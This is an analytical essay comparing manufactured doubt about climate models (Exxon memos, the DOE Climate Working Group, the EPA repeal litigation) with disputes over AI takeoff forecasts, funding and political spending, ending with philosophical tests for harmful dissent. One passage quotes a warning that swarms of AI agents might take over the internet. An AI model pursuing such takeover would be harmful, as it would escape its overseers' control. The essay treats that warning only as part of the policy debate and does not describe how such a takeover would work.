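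The company's scientists did not tell managers that the uncertainty was overwhelming. The uncertainty in their projections was about 21%, compared with 16% for independent scientists, and they never suggested that human-caused warming might not happen. But in a 1988 memo, J. M. Carlson of Exxon described a strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty" in public. In 1999 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, called climate models "completely unproven". In an earlier study, Supran and Oreskes found that 80% of internal documents acknowledged human-caused climate change, but only 12% of the company's newspaper advertisements styled as editorials did, while 81% expressed doubt instead.

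Five of the 12 documents were peer-reviewed publications that other scientists could read, so it goes too far to say, as some do, that Exxon hid its discoveries. Exxon and Mobil were also separate companies until 1999, and many of the advertisements were Mobil's, so a conflict between a Mobil advertisement and an Exxon memo doesn't show that either company misled the public about its own research. ExxonMobil's statements after the merger are much stronger evidence, because by then the same company had both the research and the advertising.

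Supran and colleagues had interests too, and disclosed that Supran and Oreskes had provided expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies and had supported campaigns to sell fossil fuel shares. The Rockefeller Family Fund helped pay for the study. These are good reasons to check the work, which outsiders can do because the company documents and temperature records are public.

In a 1995 draft, the Global Climate Coalition's technical advisers examined several contrarian theories, including one of Richard Lindzen's. They concluded that the theories raised interesting questions but offered no convincing argument against greenhouse warming. The coalition left that section out of the version it distributed.

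### Three techniques of denial

In 2009 the public health researchers Pascal Diethelm and Martin McKee described five techniques that recur in campaigns against established science. Attacks on climate models have often used three of them: hand-picked evidence, impossible standards of proof and fake experts.

In 1998, Patrick Michaels used hand-picked evidence before Congress to call James Hansen's 1988 forecast an astounding failure. He showed only the highest of Hansen's three scenarios, though he would later favour the lowest. The highest scenario had 0.45 °C of warming by 1997, about four times what had happened.

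Rex Tillerson, Raymond's successor at ExxonMobil, asked for more than any forecast could provide. In 2015 he said that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, because the models were not good enough. No model could give an exact answer, but Exxon's own 1982 projection had given a difference of 1.3 °C. If every doubling of carbon dioxide causes the same warming, this implies a climate sensitivity of

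1.3 / log₂(600/450) ≈ 3.1 °C

This matches the central estimate that Sherwood and colleagues reached in 2020. Such a close match is partly luck, but Exxon was clearly able to make a useful estimate 33 years before Tillerson dismissed the models.

The best-known use of fake experts is the Oregon Petition, which began circulating in 1998 with a letter from Seitz and an article that called climate models markedly unreliable. The article looked so much like a paper from the National Academy's journal that the academy publicly disowned it. Anyone with a science degree could sign. The organisers eventually collected more than 31,000 signatures, and by their own count, 39 signatories were trained in climatology.

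Honest researchers also choose data badly and expect too much of models, so recognising a technique doesn't show why someone used it. This caution applies to the most recent large dispute over climate models, which began inside the US government and involved scientists with real expertise.

### The Climate Working Group

In the spring of 2025, the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, chose five critics of mainstream climate science to write a report. Three of them, John Christy, Roy Spencer and Ross McKitrick, had long argued that models overstate warming in the tropics. The other two were Judith Curry, a climate scientist, and Steven Koonin, a physicist who had worked for the oil company BP and in the Obama administration. The Los Angeles Times (2026) reported that the White House had also dismissed more than 400 scientists who were working on the next National Climate Assessment.

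The Energy Department didn't disclose the group's existence until months after it had started work. In its legal complaint, the Environmental Defense Fund (2025) accused one member of obscuring his role by describing himself as an "unpaid person" who was available if the department needed him. Unlike the evidence about Western Fuels or Exxon, the complaint concerned secrecy and one-sided membership rather than payments from industry.

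The department published the report on 29 July 2025, the day the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to repeal its endangerment finding. The EPA had found in 2009 that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, which gave it the legal basis for limiting emissions from cars and, later, power plants. It cited the report in support of the repeal.

### What the group wrote about models

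In their summary, the five authors wrote that climate models offer "little guidance" on how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, because the models' sensitivities range from 1.8 to 5.7 °C. They added that estimates based on data are lower and agree more closely, and that models generally run "hot", with too much warming at the surface and in the lower and middle atmosphere.

Some of the newest models are too sensitive, and the mismatch in the tropical atmosphere is real. But in 2021 the IPCC based its estimate of sensitivity on several kinds of evidence, which gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. The spread of the raw models is therefore a poor measure of how much scientists know. The group discussed the IPCC's range in the body of the report but left it out of the summary.

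One of the lower estimates came from Nicholas Lewis, an independent researcher who reworked Sherwood and colleagues' evidence in 2022. Lewis changed some of the methods and data and got a likely range of 1.75 to 2.7 °C, with a central estimate of about 2.2 °C. In the feedback formula, that central estimate means feedbacks add about 0.45 °C for each degree of warming instead of about 0.6 °C. Lewis's paper belongs in any fair review, but it is one analysis among many, and its central estimate still implies more than 2 °C of eventual warming if carbon dioxide doubles.

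Whether climate models overestimate surface warming depends on the comparison. On average, the newest models simulate faster warming over the past 55 years than was observed. But *How well have CMIP3, CMIP5 and CMIP6 future climate projections portrayed* (Carvalho, Rafael and colleagues, 2022) compared projections from three generations of models with recent temperatures and found that the projections had slightly underestimated the warming. Reporting only the first result would be misleading.

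The group also wrote that US policy would have undetectably small direct effects on the global climate. This claim depends more on the American share of the world's emissions than on climate models, but it was useful to the EPA, which had proposed to argue that limiting vehicle emissions would be futile.

### The scientists' review and the authors' defence

More than 85 scientists responded within about a month with a review of over 400 pages, *Climate Experts' Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report* (Dessler and Kopp, 2025). Dessler and Kopp edited the review and submitted it to both agencies and the National Academies. The reviewers accused the group of selecting evidence, overemphasising uncertainty, misquoting research and dismissing most of the published literature. In a separate review, the National Academies found that the 2009 finding had been accurate and that the evidence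 for it was now stronger.

Dessler and Kopp also compared the group's approach to the way the tobacco industry created artificial doubt. Readers can check the accusations of misquotation and selective evidence against the cited studies. If the tobacco comparison is meant to describe purpose as well as method, it is harder to check, because the reviewers had no document like the 1969 memo.

The five authors had explained in their preface that they agreed to write the report on condition that no government official would have editorial control. They had about two months to produce a draft, so they concentrated on published evidence they thought the major assessments had neglected. Wright wrote that he had chosen them to improve the debate and had not influenced their conclusions. When the long review appeared, Curry welcomed it as the debate the group had wanted.

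This defence is partly sound. The authors put their names on the report, and the department invited public comments, whereas the coal industry had worked through groups that disguised its role. A report can also legitimately focus on neglected evidence if readers know the selection is deliberate. But such a report can't replace a balanced assessment, and the EPA was citing this one in a decision that depended on the evidence as a whole.

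Wright dissolved the group in early September, just after the comment period ended, leaving no official group to answer the comments or correct the report. A department spokesperson said in Axios' *Battles aren't ending over DOE's contrarian climate science* (2025) that the department would keep taking part in the debate.

### The ruling on secrecy

The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists had sued in August under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. The law requires federal advisory committees to hold open meetings, publish their records and have a fair balance of viewpoints. The two groups argued that dissolving the committee should not end their case, and the case continued.

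The Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* lists the rulings that followed. On 17 September, Judge William Young rejected the argument that the group had only exchanged facts or information with an official, which would have exempted it from the law. He also found that the group's report gave advice on climate policy and did more than review the literature. But he refused to order the immediate release of its records.

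In December, Judge Young ordered the Department of Energy to hand over records on the climate working group. The government's lawyer said at the hearing that the government was not contesting the merits of the case, according to E&E News' *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*. In January, Young ordered the government to name the federal employees who had reviewed the report.

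In his final judgment on 30 January 2026, Young declared that the law had applied to the group and that releasing the records had remedied the harm caused by the secrecy. Lisa Friedman reported that he considered the violations "established as a matter of law", because the Energy Department had not denied failing to hold open meetings or assemble a balance of views. Young dismissed the EPA from the case because he found no persuasive evidence that anyone outside the department had broken the law.

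Young ruled on how the department had formed and run the group, not on whether its science was right, and he did not need to decide what Wright had intended. The plaintiffs alleged that Wright wanted to justify a repeal the administration had already decided on. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Judge Rules Department Of Energy's Climate Working Group Was Illegal* states that the department disbanded the group in the hope of avoiding legal scrutiny. Both explanations fit the timing, but they remain inferences.

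### The repeal without the report

The EPA published its final rule on 18 February 2026. According to DLA Piper's *EPA rescinds greenhouse gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), the rule repealed both the 2009 finding and all greenhouse gas standards for new vehicles. But the agency said in a footnote, quoted in Inside Climate News' *Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report*, that it was not relying on the working group's report for any part of the decision, because of concerns commenters had raised.

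The agency instead argued that the Clean Air Act did not give it the authority to regulate these emissions. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program notes that the agency justified the repeal without relying on the science or evaluating it. People briefed on the rule told E&E News that officials had removed the draft's attacks on the scientific record (*EPA yanks attacks on climate science from endangerment repeal*). The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out that the agency still mentioned its administrator's concerns about the 2009 science but said it did not need to resolve them. The agency could therefore keep those concerns in the rule without having to defend them.

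The EPA told Inside Climate News that it "did not engage at all" with the working group, which is consistent with Young's decision to dismiss the agency from the lawsuit. But the EPA had used the group's work in its proposal, so it had at least treated the report as useful evidence before the criticism.

The reviewers may therefore have helped to remove a weak scientific argument without changing the policy. This fits the plaintiffs' claim that the administration had decided on repeal before seeing the evidence. It also fits a simpler explanation, that the agency's lawyers thought a legal argument was more likely to survive in court. E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* suggests that the agency took note of warnings that it could lose if it did not address the National Academies' findings.

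Opponents challenged the repeal of the endangerment finding in the federal appeals court in Washington on the day it was published. In June, *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process* (Chemnick, 2026) reported a further challenge from environmental and public health groups, who said the EPA had not followed adequate procedures. By then, the court had set deadlines only for preliminary motions. In *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update*, Menton (2026), who supports the repeal, quotes an April order in which the court said it would ask for briefing proposals after ruling on those motions.

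The working group's report came up again on 29 July, when about 20 states, several cities and environmental groups asked the court to pause the case for 30 days. They said, as quoted in Menton's *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), that the EPA had first based its futility argument on a draft of the report, but in the final rule had substituted a new analysis whose methods and data it had not previously disclosed. Menton called the request a trivial excuse for delay. In mid-August, Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026) reported that the court had not yet set a schedule for the main arguments.

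## Who has drawn the climate comparison in AI, and the evidence of interested doubt

Historians know how companies promoted doubt about climate models because they can read the companies' memos and plans. AI companies' internal papers are mostly private, so people who accuse someone in the AI dispute of repeating the climate campaign usually rely on public statements and on who stands to gain. They have accused AI companies, left-wing intellectuals and people who warn about AI. One critic used a climate comparison against the AI 2027 model.

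### A warning from 2018

Baum (2018), in *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, asked whether the tobacco strategy might spread to superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. Baum distinguished two kinds of scepticism by their purpose. Intellectual scepticism is meant to improve understanding of the subject, while politicised scepticism is doubt that somebody expresses in public to achieve something else, such as avoiding regulation. Baum accepted that one statement can have both purposes, and left open whether the sceptics were right.

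At the time, Baum found only hints of politicised scepticism. Sceptics were not running advertising campaigns and mostly did not attack researchers who worried about superintelligence. But some AI researchers seemed to play down bold predictions to protect their field, which had lost funding in the 1970s after earlier promises failed. Executives such as Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company also expressed doubts, and had a commercial reason to make AI seem safe. Baum acknowledged that claims about Zuckerberg's motives might be conjecture.

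Baum expected the strategy to work well if companies adopted it. Outside scientists assessed the dangers of smoking, but many of the people who know most about AI work for the companies that build it. Baum compared this to leaving cancer research to the agronomists who grow tobacco. Some of the companies also run social networks and search engines, which gives them unusual influence over public opinion. Nobody can study a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet, so honest doubt will last longer than it did about cigarettes, and companies could use that doubt.

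Baum also considered the opposite possibility, that companies might express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and avoid outside regulation. Later events fit this part of the argument better. By 2025 Schmidt was predicting the mathematical breakthroughs that Gary Marcus called fantasy, and the heads of several leading AI companies now warn about AI in public.

### Progressives as the deniers

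In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman argues that progressives, his own political side, now treat AI as the right treated climate change. His examples include Noam Chomsky, who dismissed chatbots as pattern-matching engines, and Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, who called language models "stochastic parrots". In Bregman's account, sceptics first said that AI only imitates, then that it cannot reason, then that no serious business uses it, and then that its revenue is a bubble. He compares this to climate contrarians, who went from denying warming to saying it would cost too much to stop.

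Such a retreat counts against a critic who made all the claims in turn, but Bregman attributes the sequence to sceptics as a group, many of whom may have held only one of these positions. His case is stronger when he checks a particular claim. Sceptics often cite an MIT study's finding that 95% of companies' AI trials brought no measurable return. According to Bregman, that figure includes the 80% of companies that never ran a trial, so the 5% that succeeded were a quarter of the 20% that tried.

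Bregman is less careful with METR's time horizons, which he compares to the carbon dioxide graph in Al Gore's 2006 film. He gives horizons of 30 seconds for 2022 and six hours for 2025, and says AI capabilities now double every three months. Going from 30 seconds to six hours takes about nine and a half doublings, so over three years his figures give a doubling time of nearly four months. Three months is close to METR's doubling time since 2024, the shortest of the three doubling times it gives.

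Bregman also answers the objection that AI executives profit from dramatic forecasts. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, for example, gives a 60% chance that AI will be building more powerful AI by itself by 2028. Bregman replies that academics with no financial stake have also moved their forecasts earlier. This is the right kind of evidence, but many academics rely on the same METR graph and company announcements, so their agreement is only partly independent.

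Bregman's examples are not evidence of interested doubt. He doesn't accuse Chomsky, Bender or Gebru of being paid to doubt, and their doubts are mainly about whether AI can think. Someone could accept every point on METR's graph and still expect a shortage of chips to prevent a takeoff.

The word "denial" can also make such a person easy to ignore. Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* responds to an article by Louis Rosenberg, the head of an AI company, who explained scepticism about AI as the first stage of grief. Its author, Richard Stevens, objects that Rosenberg named no denialists, and that denialism means rejecting established facts, which is different from the psychological reaction Rosenberg described. Mind Matters belongs to the Discovery Institute, which is best known for opposing the theory of evolution, but the objection is sound. People can reasonably doubt that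 AI will become superintelligent in 2027, because that is a forecast and not an established fact like AI's rapid improvement so far.

### Alarm as a strategy

AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that studies automated decisions, has published the reverse of Bregman's argument. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that tobacco companies asked for more research, whereas AI executives talk about catastrophes that might happen one day. This talk, in Kayser-Bril's view, makes documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes look small, and suggests that only the makers of such powerful systems can control them.

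His evidence is mainly about timing. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in developing new language models, but none of them paused. By September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating the warning about extinction and praising voluntary rules that the companies had designed. A few months later, she pushed to weaken the Act.

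These events could reflect a strategy, or executives who were worried but unwilling to stop while their competitors continued. Kayser-Bril concedes that the companies probably did not agree on a plan in secret, and thinks it more likely that they noticed the story worked and kept telling it. He has no equivalent of the 1969 tobacco memo. The mathematician I. J. Good also described an intelligence explosion in 1965, long before the companies existed.

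Kayser-Bril also notes that technology companies still use the older method for other products. In a trial in March 2026 over whether their products are addictive, experts from Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame them. A company can therefore promote doubt about present harms and confidence about future abilities at the same time.

The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, similarly argues that companies' promise of imminent artificial general intelligence is skewing debates about how AI affects society. If so, a forecast of rapid takeoff helps the companies even when independent researchers produce it, and a technical critique of that forecast works against their interests.

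### Two warnings as one false alarm

Some writers who reject climate warnings think AI warnings are more of the same. The Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* points to people who have issued both. Bill McKibben wrote an influential book on global warming in 1989 and signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI in 2023. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which keeps the Doomsday Clock, lists both climate change and AI as threats to humanity. The article argues that the predicted catastrophes never arrive on time and that the demands for government control continue anyway.

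The overlap doesn't show that either warning is wrong. The failed predictions the article cites, such as drowned coastal cities, differ from the temperature projections that climate modellers published, most of which matched the warming that followed. The article also cites Yale research that found no major disruption to American employment. This is a fair answer to politicians who say that AI is already destroying jobs on a large scale, but it has little bearing on takeoff models, which describe what happens after AI automates its own research.

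President Trump made the same connection in September 2026, two days after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk had since expressed similar views. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) quotes Trump calling the fear of AI taking over "even wilder" than the "Global Warming Scam". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he also suggested that those calling for guardrails on AI were the people who had warned about climate change. Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026) notes that Trump put his impeachments and the investigation into his links with Russia in the same category. His accusation is about motives and could be made whether or not a forecast was good.

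### The model that borrowed from Jupiter

Peter Johnson used the comparison against the forecasters in 2025, in the online discussion where he asked them to publish perturbation tests. He asked readers to imagine a climate model in which the effect of carbon was multiplied in 2028 by somewhere between two and infinity, and the researchers explained this by saying "that's what we think might be happening in Jupiter".

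Lifland replied that he didn't understand the reference to Jupiter, since his model was about events on Earth. Johnson explained that the forecasters had justified their superexponential curve by an analogy with people, and language models are not people. Johnson wanted the forecasters to say so if they were relying instead on the recent speedup in METR's data.

Lifland also answered that climate change is fundamentally easier to model quantitatively on solid grounds than the arrival of advanced AI. He thought even climate forecasters disagreed about some settings for qualitative reasons, though he said he was far from an expert. He argued that AI forecasters have to use intuitive estimates, as intelligence analysts and professional forecasters often do.

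Johnson did not object to publishing the model, but he disliked how the forecasters presented it and the publicity it received, which reached *The New York Times*. Lifland agreed that the model would ideally have been more rigorous, and apologised if there had been any overclaiming in the media work.

The comparison with Jupiter is somewhat unfair, because people and AI systems at least attempt the same tasks. But Johnson identified a real problem. Climate scientists can learn from other planets because radiation follows the same laws everywhere, whereas nobody has shown that AI systems learn long tasks in the way people do. Lifland's answer concedes most of this difference. Climate contrarians dispute models built on well-tested physics. The forecasters' model is not comparable, because its most influential assumption was a judgement, so Johnson does not resemble a contrarian in disputing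 it.

Another participant worried that people would see pages of numbers, feel unable to argue with them and be persuaded by a document that had not made a full case. Lifland said he had similar concerns about other forecasts and had tried to be clear about how uncertain and rough his model was. Readers can trust a model more than its evidence supports because it looks technical, which is the opposite danger from manufactured doubt. One of the AI 2027 authors was also cautious about comparing the scenario with climate work. About a hundred people had commented on AI 2027 before publication, but the author did not claim that it had been reviewed more thoroughly than climate scenarios.

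### Officials who said the forecasts had failed

The clearest political use of doubt about takeoff came from the White House. In August 2025 its adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, the venture capitalist David Sacks, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He said they depended on a rapid takeoff, in which the leading AI improves itself and leaves all others behind. Instead, he argued, the leading models had similar test scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were becoming specialised. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces his argument.

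These observations were reasonable evidence that no company had pulled far ahead, and Tadepalli later made a similar argument from Google's recovery. But the observations could not show that the takeoff forecasts were wrong, because AI had not yet automated AI research. In AI 2027, that phase begins in 2027. Sacks was also less certain than his opening line suggests. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quotes him writing that the race was highly dynamic and "this could change".

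Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, wrote after the release of OpenAI's GPT-5 that the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong". Prinz, a commentator, replied that this conclusion depended on OpenAI's choice of name, because the company had called a cheap, fast model GPT-5 when it also had a stronger one that had won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Marcus's *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* later described Krishnan as angry that the scenario had misled him, after one of its creators moved the date back.

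Marcus and Krishnan were right that the forecast had changed, but moving a date by a few years does not show that the event is decades away. The forecasters have since moved their dates earlier again, so officials who had treated the delay as a refutation would have had to reverse their view within a year.

Sacks has clearer interests than critics like titotal. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that Sacks has close ties to Silicon Valley investors and has long opposed regulating AI. That is a good reason to check his claims, but it doesn't show that he disbelieves them.

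By September 2026, David Sacks was questioning the motives of people who warned about AI. He told an interviewer, "I think this is becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Basu reports that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested the warnings were a coordinated "psyop" connected to the elections. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, adds that he suggested someone had orchestrated the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher. Evidence could support or refute such a claim, but even proof that the resignation was staged would not show how fast AI is improving.

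### Money in the elections

The AI industry's political spending is easier to document than its motives. Much of it goes through super PACs, American groups that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections but cannot give it directly to candidates. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes two rival networks. One, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and is funded by OpenAI's president and investors in the company. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that super PACs backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz aimed to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who proposed them.

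The other network, Public First, supports stricter rules. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions more to a related nonprofit on condition that it did not spend the money on elections. The AI industry therefore funds both sides of the argument over regulation, far more than the oil companies did in the 1990s.

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million (about 42%) supporting or opposing a single candidate, Alex Bores, in a Democratic primary in New York. They were more cautious in the general election, and by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races. Sledge's sources thought they were cautious because the public had turned against AI. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans the networks backed lost.

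Leading the Future's spending shows that people with a financial interest in AI are trying to prevent regulation, but it is not evidence that they are promoting doubt about takeoff models. A campaign group can oppose a state law without saying anything about when AI will automate AI research, and the group's donors may expect that to happen soon.

### Money behind the warnings

Sacks argues that funders on the other side have manufactured alarm. He calls the groups that warn about AI a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and relies on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how people talk about technology. Roytburg reports that Weiss-Blatt lists hundreds of groups and traces much of their money to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. The donors include the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. By Weiss-Blatt's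 count, they have given more than $1 billion to study or reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, and Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest source.

A few donors with similar views can affect which questions researchers study and whom organisations hire. People who ask who funds climate contrarians should also ask who funds AI forecasters. Open Philanthropy employed both Cotra and Davidson when they wrote their 2020 and 2023 forecasts, so it directly funded some of the best-known models. But Cotra's median date of 2050 would be a surprising result if Open Philanthropy had been paying for alarming forecasts.

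The claim that this money explains public distrust of AI is much weaker. Sacks cites a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. The two countries differ in many ways besides donations to AI safety groups. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the donors' main concerns. He also argued that a risk does not become less serious because some rich people believe in it. Open Philanthropy said that AI could bring enormous benefits as well as unprecedented risks, and that it supported nonpartisan work to manage them.

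Weiss-Blatt's list shows that the groups share funding and language, but not that they coordinate or disbelieve what they say. Proving that the alarm was manufactured would require the kind of evidence historians found for manufactured doubt, such as a memo in which a donor or executive privately rejects the warnings and explains why promoting them is useful.

### Payments for technical critiques

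The forecasters' own organisation paid titotal and Johnson for their criticism of the AI 2027 model, which is close to the opposite of the tobacco strategy.

Neither the election spending nor Weiss-Blatt's list is evidence that AI companies or their investors have paid anyone to criticise a takeoff model, but they don't rule it out. American election records cover campaign spending, not grants to researchers, and most charities, including think tanks, do not have to name their donors publicly. Baum noted in 2018 that critics had accused technology companies of using money to influence academic and think-tank research on regulation, although others disputed some of the accusations. Much of the proof against tobacco and oil companies came out years later, through leaks and lawsuits, so a lack of documents now would prove little.

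### Why the interests differ from those in climate

An oil company loses if people believe its product will cause rapid warming. An AI company may gain if people believe its product will soon do the work of its best engineers, because investors and customers want such a product. But it loses if the same belief leads governments to restrict it. The table gives the main incentives on each side but does not show what the members of each group believe.

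| Group | Possible gain from short timelines | Possible gain from doubt |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Investment, customers and recruits | Less regulation |
| Chipmakers | More orders for AI chips | No deliberate slowdown in building data centres |
| AI safety groups and forecasters | Donations and attention | Little |
| Critics of AI's present harms | Little | More attention to those harms |
| Officials who oppose regulation | A stronger case for racing China | A weaker case for new laws |

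The leading companies have mostly published short timelines. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, notes that the scenario's dates were close to Amodei's and probably Altman's. They were also fairly close to those on two public forecasting sites, where the most likely year for artificial general intelligence was around 2027 and the median was 2031, though MIRI cautions that the sites were forecasting a different milestone from a superhuman coder. A critic who attacks AI 2027's dates as too early is also disagreeing with some of the most powerful people in the industry, whereas climate contrarians were usually on the same side as the oil companies.

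In September 2026, Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had called for regulation that could bankrupt them. AI leaders may be doing so because they believe the danger is real. Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be capable of taking over the entire internet. The leaders might also expect the rules to hurt smaller rivals more, or want credit for caution without giving up much. But the warnings did have a financial cost. ABC News reports that stocks slipped on the Monday after Amodei's essay as investors considered a slower expansion of AI.

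Other companies have more to gain if people are not alarmed about AI. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use, called the risks overblown and agreed with Trump by telephone that the alarm was excessive. His position is closer to an oil executive's, because slower AI development would reduce Nvidia's sales. But Nvidia also benefits when people believe that AI will soon be much more powerful, so Huang has much more commercial reason to doubt that AI is dangerous than to doubt that it will advance quickly.

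It is hard to infer a critic's interests from the conclusion of a technical critique. An investor could read titotal's work as a reason to put less money into AI companies, while a lobbyist for one of those companies could cite it as a reason to delay regulation.

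## Tests for telling scrutiny from manufactured doubt

Philosophers of science have looked for ways to distinguish dissent that improves knowledge from dissent that hinders it, but they disagree about whether any general test can do this. Most of their examples come from fields with well-established findings to attack, and AI forecasting has few such findings.

### How dissent can harm research

The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, offered scientists $10,000 for results that contradicted the IPCC's 2007 report. In *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, Biddle and Leuschner (2015) tried to explain what was wrong with the offer and found it surprisingly difficult. Wanting a particular result can't be the problem, because scientists often have a good idea how an experiment should turn out and question their own work if it doesn't. Wanting money or fame isn't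 enough to explain it either, because researchers who compete for credit tend to spread out over more approaches, which helps the whole field.

Their own explanation has four steps:

1. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide how much is enough. That depends partly on the cost of a mistake. A company should be surer that a drug is safe than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.
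2. Research communities settle many of these decisions by convention, so that readers know roughly how far to trust a result.
3. A researcher who breaks a convention can make a preferred result more likely, which moves the risk of a mistake from one group to another.
4. If the result protects a powerful industry, its allies will publicise it whatever its quality, and other scientists will have to keep answering it.

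Research on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, illustrates the third step. About 90% of government-funded studies of low doses found a link to harmful effects, but no industry-funded study did. Some of the industry's researchers had used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to oestrogen, although bisphenol A is toxic because it resembles oestrogen. This broke toxicologists' convention of choosing animals that respond to the kind of substance under test.

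Biddle and Leuschner conclude that dissent from a hypothesis harms knowledge if it meets all of these conditions:

- Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
- The dissenting research breaks established standards.
- It avoids risks to producers at the expense of risks to the public.
- Those two kinds of risk fall largely on different people.

The harm is that scientists lose time answering the same objections repeatedly, sometimes before Congress, and that fear may lead others to avoid a topic or soften their conclusions. Biddle and Leuschner accept that the evidence for the effect of fear needs more work. They also point out that equally bad research against Einstein's theory of time would do almost no damage, because no industry would benefit from spreading it. *On epistemically detrimental dissent* develops this point and argues that skewed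 research and effective publicity are essential to the harm, while severe consequences and hidden agendas only make them more likely.

### The case against general criteria

In their 2018 book, *The Fight Against Doubt*, Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann replied that a useful criterion has to catch bad dissent and spare good dissent, because people will use it to decide whom to ignore. They go through the proposed criteria and find that each fails at one or the other.

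In *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, Miller raises two objections to Biddle and Leuschner. The first is that their condition about producers misses obvious cases. People who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or that childhood vaccines are safe, are arguing against the financial interests of drug companies. The second is that scientists often disagree about whether anyone has broken a standard, as when one group discards as noise what another regards as the signal.

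Criteria based on money have the opposite fault of excluding good science. *The Fight against Doubt*, Furman's review of the book, gives two of its examples. Paul Offit, a leading defender of vaccine safety, has investments in the vaccine industry, and Rajendra Pachauri, who chaired the IPCC, had investments in alternative energy. A rule that excludes dissenters with a financial stake would, if applied evenly, exclude both men too.

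De Melo-Martín and Intemann think the real problem is distrust. Thabo Mbeki, then president of South Africa, suspected mainstream AIDS researchers of racism and turned to dissenting scientists, which led to about 330,000 avoidable deaths. The dissenters would have had little influence if he had trusted the mainstream. In an earlier article, *Who's Afraid of Dissent?* (2014), de Melo-Martín and Intemann called it "both misguided and dangerous" to treat dissent as an obstacle to policy.

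As Miller notes, the first objection doesn't refute Biddle and Leuschner, who never said their conditions would catch every case. But a test that misses AIDS denial is less useful than it seemed. The objection about standards is more serious, because an outsider who could tell which side had broken a rule often wouldn't need the test.

Others have tried to repair the criteria. Paetkau (2024), in *Inductive risk and epistemically detrimental dissent in policy-relevant science*, proposes treating each condition as a matter of degree and judging them together. Miller replaces them with three faults, any of which is enough: an illegitimate political process, an unfair distribution of risks, or a standard of evidence outside the workable range. In one of Miller's examples, an industry researcher fed ladybirds genetically modified corn, and after eight days almost all had died. In the next experiment,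 the researcher stopped recording after seven days and declared the corn safe. Anyone can recognise this fault without knowing the researcher's motives. Legitimacy and fairness are harder to judge, and people who disagree about a policy will probably disagree about them too.

Exposing a campaign is also different from silencing a critic. Leuschner argued in 2018 that revealing manufactured dissent is necessary to protect public debate. Nash wrote *In defense of “targeting” some dissent about science* in reply to de Melo-Martín and Intemann, arguing that leaving dissent alone can also be dangerous. Publishing a tobacco company's memo seems clearly justified on either view, since it gives people more information and leaves everyone free to keep arguing.

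### Why motive doesn't settle whether a claim is true

Biddle and Leuschner considered a test based on motive and thought it plausible that dissent motivated solely by politics or money would be harmful. They rejected the test as a practical guide because many climate contrarians may sincerely believe what they say, and because a scientist's motives are extremely difficult to prove. Applying the test is harder still because, as Baum points out, one statement can be both an honest argument and a political tool.

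Motive does matter when we have to take a critic's word. By Bayes' rule, hearing that a critic has attacked a model should multiply our odds that the model is flawed by

*P*(attack if the model is flawed) / *P*(attack if the model is sound)

If a lobbyist would attack a model 90% of the time whether it was flawed or sound, the attack is no evidence of a flaw. If a critic attacks 60% of flawed models and 10% of sound ones, an attack is six times as likely if the model is flawed. But once we can check the argument ourselves, we no longer depend on the critic's word. For example, the bug in the AI 2027 code would have moved the forecast by nine months no matter who had found it.

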